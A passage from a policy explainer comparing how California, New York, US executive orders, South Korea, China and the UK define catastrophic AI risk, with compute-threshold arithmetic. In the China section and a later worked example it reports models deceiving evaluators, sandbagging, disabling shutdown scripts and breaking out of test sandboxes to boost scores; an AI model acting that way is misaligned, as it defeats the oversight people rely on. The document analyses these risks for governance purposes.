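New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm. SB 53 has no such provision, but it doesn't forbid the argument. New York's regulator might also use its rule-making power to explain what a "single incident" is. Until it does, courts in the two states could read the same words differently.

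Summaries can also misstate the definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts evasion of control as catastrophic risk only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, that condition is part of the definition of a reportable incident involving deception, not the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Three invented incidents

We assume in each case that the model is a frontier model and that its developer could have foreseen a material risk of this kind of harm. The answers are the same in both states once New York's law is in force.

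A model working as an unsupervised agent attacks hospital computers. Ten hospitals close for several days, and 60 patients die who would otherwise have lived, six at each hospital.

An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list and 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50, so the case depends on whether the deaths came from a "single incident". If the model broke into one records company that all ten hospitals used, there was probably one incident with 60 deaths, and the definition covers it. If it broke into each hospital separately over two months, there may have been ten incidents with six deaths each, all well below the threshold.

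The July draft of SB 53 would have treated the ten attacks as one course of conduct, but the 60 deaths would have fallen short of its threshold of 100. Under SB 1047, the attacks could have counted as a series, and a court would have had to decide whether 60 deaths were "mass casualties".

Other words in the definitions could change the result even if there was only one break-in. If a criminal chose the hospitals and approved each step, there was meaningful human oversight, so the attack is no longer on the list. The total would also be too low if doctors could trace only 45 deaths to the closures, unless at least six other patients were seriously injured.

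In one hypothetical case, an unsupervised model attacks a payment company and shuts it down for a week. The company and its customers lose $1.2 billion, made up of $900 million in missed sales, $200 million in destroyed data and equipment, and $100 million in stolen money.

Here the deciding words are "damage to, or loss of, property". The destroyed data and equipment count, and so does the stolen money:

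$200 million + $100 million = $300 million.

A sale that a shop hoped to make is not normally its property. Lawyers could argue that some of the lost revenue was already owed under contracts, and that a right to payment is intangible property. But they would need to show this for more than $700 million of the $900 million, so the loss probably falls outside the definition. A $3 billion fall in the company's share price would make no difference.

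The older phrase, "rights in money or property", might have given them a slightly better argument, although a hoped-for sale isn't obviously a right either. SB 1047 was much broader on this point. It required $500 million of "damage" without mentioning property, so it might well have covered this attack if the payment company counted as critical infrastructure.

Someone asks a model how to make a toxin, follows its instructions and releases the toxin in a crowded building. Twelve people die and 58 are seriously injured. The same instructions are in several textbooks.

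The total of 70 is above the threshold, but the exclusion for public information probably applies. If the model only repeated what the textbooks contain, the information was available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The help also might not have been "expert-level."

The exclusion probably wouldn't apply to the model's help if it spent three weeks correcting the person's mistakes and adapting the method to their equipment, because a textbook can't do that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew a similar contrast between a search engine that points to information about pathogens and a model that guides someone through making one.

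Showing that an older chatbot gives the same advice wouldn't help the developer either, because the other source can't be a foundation model. SB 1047 was more lenient, since it ruled out only *covered* models, and a smaller chatbot might not have been one.

### The case for and against the numbers

The main advantage of a numerical threshold is certainty. After an accident, a company and a regulator can count the casualties, whereas under SB 1047 they might have argued over whether 15 deaths were "mass casualties". The two thresholds are the clearest part of SB 53's definition, though the Chamber of Progress complained that it "lacks clear and objective thresholds". Most of the uncertainty comes from words like "material" and "meaningful".

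The numbers are less useful before an accident, when developers have to assess the risk. No test can reliably distinguish a model that might contribute to 45 deaths from one that might contribute to 55. This hardly matters for an engineered epidemic or an attack on the power grid, which could kill far more people.

High thresholds also keep the law narrow, so companies and officials can concentrate on rare disasters. At the September 2025 hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves, and said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". The enacted text almost certainly doesn't cover it, because the casualties must come from a single incident and each suicide would normally be a separate one. The definition wouldn't cover even a hundred such deaths in a year, which is twice the casualty figure.

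Repeated thefts are harder to classify. Suppose an unsupervised model cheats three million people out of $500 each, $1.5 billion in total. The definition covers this if the whole operation counts as one incident, but not if each fraud is a separate incident, since each would fall far below the threshold. Wiener told the committee that he had in mind cybercrimes affecting huge numbers of people, and SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally. But lawmakers deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", the words that would most clearly have covered this operation, and a court would probably give that deletion some weight.

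Slow and diffuse harms fit the definition less well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed job losses, damage to privacy and the environment, and dependence on a few companies. It noted that some of these harms had already occurred, while loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users were less established. The definition therefore leaves out some of the harms with the best evidence. That is reasonable for a law about disaster planning, but other laws are needed to address the harms it leaves out.

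SB 53 also doesn't adjust its dollar figure for inflation, although SB 1047 would have done so every year. With inflation at 3%, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the definition would gradually become broader. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, but New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in annual reports that begin in 2028.

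The phrase "single incident" is probably a bigger problem than either numerical threshold. Lawmakers could keep both thresholds and restore "scheme, or course of conduct", which would cover the ten separate hospital attacks and the mass fraud without extending the law to unemployment or pollution. Courts would have to decide which events belong to the same scheme, but criminal courts already decide similar questions.

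## How US presidential orders define the risk, from 2023 to 2026

California and New York define a disaster, then consider whether a frontier model could contribute to it. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump instead singled out a type of model. Biden's order of October 2023 publicly defined that type by the dangerous tasks it could perform. Trump's order of June 2026 considers only a model's ability to hack, and lets officials set the threshold in secret. For more than 16 months between the two orders, neither definition was in effect.

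### Biden's "dual-use foundation model"

Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation model", since the same abilities can serve ordinary users and attackers. Its text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets four conditions:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that the model learned from raw data without human labels.
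- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, in tasks that create "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety".

The last phrase comes almost word for word from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on the same interests. Biden's order requires only a "serious risk" and gives no number of deaths, dollar figure or minimum probability.

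It does give three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

1. It substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
3. It can evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

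California's later list resembles the one in Biden's order. It covers help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and evasion of control, but leaves out cyberattacks under meaningful human oversight. Biden's order made no such exception, because it defined the risk by what a model could do.

The words "such as" before the examples left room for other dangers. A model that was very good at manipulating financial markets, for instance, might have qualified, even though none of the three examples was specifically economic.

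Safeguards didn't take a model out of the category. A model that refused every question about pathogens still counted if it had the relevant knowledge and someone could easily remove the refusals. The European Commission later took much the same position on systemic risk.

The requirement of tens of billions of parameters is the weakest part of the definition. A model with five billion parameters would not count as a dual-use foundation model, even if it were excellent at designing toxins.

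### The thresholds for reporting

An official can't easily tell from the outside whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models whose developers had to report to the government, and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, two interim thresholds applied:

- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for any model;
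- more than 10^23 for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins.

Counting integer operations as well meant that a developer could not escape the rule by using a different kind of arithmetic.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. Specialised biology models are often much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have excluded nearly all of them. The largest version of ESM3, the family of protein-design models that probably falls outside the EU's rules, exceeded Biden's biological threshold by a factor of about ten.

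The thresholds and the definition did not match. Take a general model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

This model was large enough for the definition and might have been good at dangerous tasks, but it used less than 3% of the compute that triggered a report. Conversely, a biology model with five billion parameters might exceed 10^23 operations and still be too small for the definition. The interim rule covered "any model" above the thresholds, so in practice compute probably mattered more than the definition.

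Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well. The interim threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, along with fast connections inside a single data center. At that speed,

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, but the figure shows that officials were looking for any site that could train a reportable model within weeks.

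A separate category in the order covered only hacking. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The interim test for such models was also 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size just described.

### Why Biden used the Defense Production Act

Biden made the reports on models and clusters compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He reasoned that the government had to verify the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI" for defense and critical infrastructure.

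Companies had to tell the government about planned training, who held a model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The duty could apply before development began, because it covered any company "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model. These reporting provisions did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing one.

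The legal argument was plausible but somewhat strained. A government that relies on AI for defense has good reason to ask whether the AI is secure. A law about industrial supply is a less obvious basis for monitoring a commercial product on the grounds that it might help someone start an epidemic. A statute written for the purpose would have provided a firmer legal basis and been harder for the next president to remove.

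### What ended in January 2025

Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The rescission ended the federal definition, the instruction to collect reports, the interim thresholds, and the Commerce Department's task of updating them. The Defense Production Act was unaffected, so a later president could try the same approach.

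Work that agencies had already done under Biden's order did not automatically end. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, told officials to review it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduce that instruction. California and New York later used the 10^26 figure from Biden's order in their definitions of a frontier model.

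### From danger to dominance

Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) set a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. Like Biden's order, it defined artificial intelligence by reference to an existing statute, but it had no category for dangerous models. It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

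Trump released the AI Action Plan in July 2025. It recommended that the government evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, omits this recommendation and summarises the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". The plan only made recommendations and did not create a legal category to replace Biden's.

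The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order directed at state AI laws, calls Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and describes the United States as being in a race with its adversaries. If the worst outcome is that a rival wins this race, a rule that slows American companies adds to the danger. This is a serious argument against licensing or long delays before release, but a much weaker one against Biden's reporting rule, which let companies train and release whatever they wanted as long as they told the government about the largest models.

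### Trump's "covered frontier model"

Six months later, Trump created a category of his own. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 uses the term "covered frontier model" throughout but doesn't define it. According to the text in the Federal Register, officials must instead set up a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and choose the threshold a model must reach to belong in the category. In effect,

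covered frontier model = cyber capability at or above a threshold,

where outsiders know neither how officials measure the capability nor where the threshold is.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes "such a determination". The phrase seems to refer to the choice of threshold. The director must first consult the president's science adviser and the government's senior cybersecurity officials, among others. The order doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold. A developer can ask the federal government, and presumably the NSA would answer.

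A model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would closely fit Biden's first example, provided it was large and general enough. It could not be a covered frontier model under Trump's order. A small model that is very good at hacking could be one, although Biden's definition would have excluded it for having too few parameters.

The narrow scope makes more sense given the category's other purpose, which is to get covered frontier models to defenders. Trump's order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service compares the approach to the treatment of sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. The order also provides a voluntary scheme for early access. A model that can find a flaw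 in a bank's software is useful to both a thief and the bank, and the bank benefits from having it first. Early access would do much less to protect a hospital's patients from a new pathogen.

The Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards AI security, such as protecting models from attack. Some concern about control remained. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum under which the AI that national security agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That standard covers the government's own systems and doesn't add uncontrollable models to the category in Executive Order 14409.

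The public had little influence on the order's wording. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed order was nearly identical to a leaked draft Politico published on May 22.

### What officials decided by August

Officials had until August 1 to develop the benchmarking process, determine the threshold and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. In late July it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model and whether the review would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

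On August 3 the White House said it had finalized the framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the tests concern hacking and that the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

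The announcement was about the framework, which is the procedure for cooperating with developers. The framework would be hard to run without a threshold, so the NSA's director has probably set one, but the administration has not published it. Later in August, the agency's deputy director said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models and did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the agency gets that access, the threshold will matter less for deciding which models to test and more for deciding what happens after testing.

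The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The article calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which describes how it works in practice, since the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other official documents. The old term remains in statutes, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

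The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that SI takes its meaning from the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. This definition plausibly includes spam filters. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but the order doesn't create a new category for extremely powerful models. An agency's reference to "SI risk" therefore need not refer to catastrophic risk, and calling a model SI doesn't make it a covered frontier model.

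Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the immediate problem for compliance staff is having two vocabularies for the same systems. Federal documents will refer to SI while state laws, contracts and company policies still refer to AI.

A later change in statute could matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of SI, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order cites no consultation on the name except a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65% preferred "super" to "superior" intelligence.

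If Congress did adopt a new definition, Wiley expects that it would affect laws that authorize federal AI research and the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A broad definition would mostly preserve those programs under another name, but one limited to systems that outperform people could leave ordinary AI outside laws that now cover it.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace all of this with a statutory definition but has not yet agreed on one. The Congressional Research Service discusses two proposals with different approaches.

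The first is the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. This one would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for "frontier AI models". The Service's summary gives no compute threshold, list of harms or capability test for that term, and these details would decide which companies the bill affects. The category would resemble California's if Congress chose a threshold of 10^26 operations, and would be closer to Trump's if it chose a cyber benchmark.

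The other is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, which would require developers to have certain AI models evaluated before deployment. The bill is mainly about discrimination, so it is closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, than to those on systemic risk.

A precise definition of frontier models matters most for the draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September, which would let the federal government block unsafe models. A vague definition does limited harm in a voluntary scheme, but a company whose model was blocked would challenge the wording in court.

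### Comparing the two approaches

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control and other serious risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| How officials identify models | Public definition; compute thresholds for reporting | Classified benchmarks |
| Who sets the threshold | Secretary of Commerce, after interim figures from the president | Director of the NSA |
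| Effect on developers | Mandatory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
| Status in December 2026 | Rescinded | In force |

The case for Biden's broad category is that officials can infer little about a model's danger in one field from its skill in another. A model can be mediocre at hacking but excellent at biology, and a cyber test alone would miss that. Leaving the list open also allowed for dangers nobody had thought of in 2023.

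Trump's narrower category has an advantage: officials can measure what it covers. They can give a model a computer to break into and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can safely test whether a novice with a chatbot could start an epidemic. The NSA also knows far more about hacking than about pathogens. These are good reasons to start with cyber capability and not to assign biology to the NSA, but they don't explain why no other agency has a similar task for biological weapons.

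Biden's definition and thresholds were public, so a developer could estimate its own compute and tell whether it exceeded a threshold. Critics could also point out mistakes, such as the requirement of tens of billions of parameters. But a company can avoid a public threshold by staying just below it.

Keeping a benchmark's questions classified makes it harder to game, because developers can't train a model to do well or badly on questions they haven't seen. It might also keep foreign governments from learning which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. Officials could hide the questions and still publish the kinds of ability they test and roughly how much is too much. Trump's order lets them share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which helps only those they choose to tell.

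*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on strengthening the order, argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same argument could apply to a secret threshold, because if the NSA decides that a model isn't covered, no outside researcher can check whether the model was harmless or the test was too easy.

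The secrecy would be easier to defend if participation were truly optional, because no company could then be penalised for breaking a rule it had never seen. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance has defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If Conner is right that the system amounts to licensing, companies need to know the rule. They have some reason to worry, because in June the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August lawmakers were already criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

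Under Biden's order, the Secretary of Commerce could revise the technical conditions after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but only the president could change the definition itself. The department therefore could not remove the definition's minimum of tens of billions of parameters, even if it proved wrong.

The NSA's director can presumably adjust the 2026 threshold much faster, because the order requires officials to "maintain" the benchmarking process as well as develop it. This speed is useful because once most new models get full marks on a hacking test, the test no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones, and someone has to write a harder test. The drawback is that a developer might not find out that its next model is covered until it asks, even though an equally capable model was not covered six months earlier.

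A president can rescind either kind of order, but a public threshold can outlast the order that created it if other governments, such as state legislatures, adopt it. They could not adopt the NSA's threshold, because it is not public.

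## Definitions in South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's main test for which AI systems need special safety measures is 10^26 operations, the same figure used in Biden's rescinded order. China has a detailed official catalogue of AI risks, but no national law that imposes duties based on it. The United Kingdom has no threshold or statutory definition, and relies on a government institute to judge which models and dangers deserve attention.

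South Korea, China and the United Kingdom all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a summit in England in November 2023. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, counts more than 25 signatories, including the EU and the United States. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, mainly meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities uses almost the same phrase. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments spoke of "severe risks", such as models that help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. These texts are not binding and set no numerical thresholds, so each country still had to decide what would trigger a duty.

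### South Korea: a number for models and a list for uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details, took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, though South Korea may have been the first single country to impose them.

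The law covers generative AI, "high-performance AI" and "high-impact AI". High-impact AI is closer to the EU's high-risk category than to its similarly worded "high-impact capabilities", because the term concerns how people use a system. High-performance AI is closer to the EU's models with systemic risk.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the science ministry set the threshold for high-performance AI in its notice on the decree, at a cumulative total of 10^26 operations. The word "cumulative" suggests that later training counts too. If a company took a system trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and spent another 2 × 10^25 on improving it, the total would be

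9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

which is over the threshold. Compute is probably not the only condition, because the ministry can also consider how advanced and how dangerous a system is. Operators of high-performance AI may have to manage its risks and protect its users throughout its life cycle, and report on how they do so.

Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer, sets out the two-part test for high-impact AI in a column for the news site inews24, 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. The system must be used in one of ten areas, which include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, medical devices, hiring and lending. It must also be able to seriously affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. Under the ministry's guidelines, this second part depends on how widespread, severe and frequent the harm could be, and how much people really control the outcome.

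A program that corrects typos in job applications would therefore not qualify, but one that ranks the applicants probably would. Having a manager approve the ranking does little to change that if the manager always accepts it. Companies must assess this themselves before they offer a product, and can ask the ministry to confirm the result if they are unsure. If the system qualifies, they have to manage its risks, protect users, prepare to explain its main criteria and training data, and publish contact details for the person who supervises it.

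The duties extend beyond the company that built the system. Shin & Kim, a law firm, notes that the Act distinguishes developers from deployers, which offer products based on someone else's AI. Lee advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment, since they may have to prove that the developer fulfilled its duties.

This list of uses covers some large-scale dangers that a compute threshold misses. A modest model that controls part of a power grid could be high-impact AI in South Korea, but its risk would not be systemic under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a frontier model used for the same purpose could be subject to both sets of duties.

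But a model could still fall outside both categories if it were very good at hacking, used less than 10^26 operations, and had no role in any of the ten areas. On August 3, Kim Sung-won and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill to let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argued that the law contains only general provisions on high-impact AI. That overlooks the duties for high-performance AI, but the group is right that a dangerous model could escape them. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, an article on the proposed amendments, counted nine bills to change the Act between June 22 and August 3.

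Companies do not yet face penalties because the government promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, though Lee stresses that the duties already apply. The period is due to end in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension because the detailed criteria were still not final, according to the newspaper report *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다"* (김, 2026). The request has some merit, since a company can't reliably assess itself against unfinished criteria, but it is a weaker argument for delaying the compute threshold, which is already a specific number.

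### China: categories of risk without a binding law

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator and has published a new version each year since 2024.

The 2025 revision, Framework 2.0, refined the categories of risk and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in it a growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14, 2026, and sorts risks by where they come from:

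- *Inherent risks* come from flaws in the technology, such as hallucination, bias, poisoned training data and unreliable safeguards.
- *Application risks* come from using or misusing it. Examples are agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people and automated cyberattacks.
- *Derivative risks* are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

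Loss of control appears in more than one category. The inherent risks include models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. The committee describes reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts and others broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that the technology might develop in ways people can't predict or control.

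The framework is far broader than the EU or American definitions. It covers chatbots inventing facts as well as threats to human survival, and it counts foreign export controls on chips as a supply-chain security risk. This breadth makes it more useful as a checklist for engineers than for deciding which few models need the strictest rules.

TC260 grades risks by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. None of these criteria measures training compute, and the first and third depend on what happens after training. The same model could presumably receive a low grade in a toy and a high one in a hospital. TC260 also calls for research into agreed guidelines on catastrophic AI risk, which suggests it considers the existing ones inadequate.

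The framework is non-binding guidance. In 央视新闻's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster CCTV, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick regulators can use to supervise companies. Chinese developers therefore have a practical reason to follow it. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, however, the framework doesn't interpret duties in an existing statute. China has binding rules for particular services, such as public chatbots, but no unified national AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the news outlet Caixin, notes.

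That may change. At a briefing on November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. He also announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to a report on the briefing, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (周, 2026). Officials would review the rules regularly, give companies time to adapt, and set up regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision. They would also push developers to disclose risks and report safety incidents. Wang did not define catastrophic risk or give a threshold for which models the law would cover.

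Later that month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually strong warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance, 青原 (2026) argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay also discussed deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and described all these risks as too international for one country to manage alone.

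According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI development. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The essay is good evidence that loss of control has become a respectable subject in Chinese politics, but much weaker evidence that the coming law will make it a legal category.

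### The United Kingdom: an institute's judgement

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a mission, quoted by IAPP, to minimize "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This remit is very broad because it covers any advance that might surprise the government.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute now focuses on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. This focus serves as an informal definition of systemic risk because it determines which dangers staff look for when they test a model. Staff can change the tests as soon as a new danger appears, without waiting for Parliament. But developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily,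 and it has no power to stop a release.

The UK government's national risk assessments also serve in place of a definition. They have treated AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, which builds up over years and can make emergencies such as cyberattacks more likely. The assessments help ministries and emergency services plan, but they impose no duties on developers.

The Labour Party promised a firmer approach before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* recounts. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had proposed a statutory code that would require companies to share test results. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned legislation, also mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful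 models but gave no details.

The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 announced 37 bills and no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) also found no dedicated AI bill. The closest measure is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would give regulatory sandboxes a statutory basis and temporarily relax existing rules for companies that use them. The government's current programme does not include the pledge on powerful models, though it could still introduce a bill it did not announce.

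### What triggers a duty

| Country | Main trigger | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A number, 10^26 operations; for high-impact AI, a list of uses and a test of seriousness | Binding duties, with penalties deferred |
| China | A category of harm in the national framework | Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick |
| United Kingdom | The institute's judgement about what to test | None, unless the developer agrees to cooperate |

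Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

During a test, the model breaks out of its isolated environment and enters another company's computers. In South Korea, the model is below half the threshold, so the high-performance duties don't apply. It also isn't high-impact unless someone uses it in one of the ten areas. In China, the incident closely matches an example in TC260's framework, but the framework itself creates no duty to report it. The British institute would probably want to examine the model, but the developer could refuse.

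The company then trains a second model with twice the parameters and twice the data, using about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. This model behaves well in every test. It exceeds South Korea's threshold, so the company is likely to have safety duties that it did not have for the first model, unless the ministry's other criteria exclude it. Officials in China and the UK would have more reason to worry about the first model, but could do less to compel the company to act.

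## Deciding which models and developers are covered

In the EU, California and New York, a developer can usually tell before training a model whether the law will cover it, because the main test is training compute. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. California and New York apply most of their duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU has no revenue test, but a developer can contest the result, and officials can add models that fall below the threshold.

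To check a particular model:

1. Confirm that it is general enough. The EU rules cover general-purpose models. The state laws cover *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data, design for general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks.
2. Estimate all the compute that goes into training it, including later fine-tuning (further training that adapts or improves a model).
3. Compare the total with 10^25 and 10^26.
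4. Work out who counts as the developer. In New York, as DWT notes, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model does not.
5. Check the connection to the place.
6. For California and New York, add up last calendar year's revenue for the developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.
7. For a model below the EU threshold, check whether the European Commission has designated it anyway.

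The fifth step varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, the test is whether the model has been placed on the market, even free of charge. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the European Commission treats that other company as the provider.

The amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's SB 53 has no such exemption and no express geographic limit, so it may reach developers based outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

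### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute, written in symbols, is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of training operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes 2 + 4 = 6.

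Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of California's. A larger model, with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, exceeds both:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

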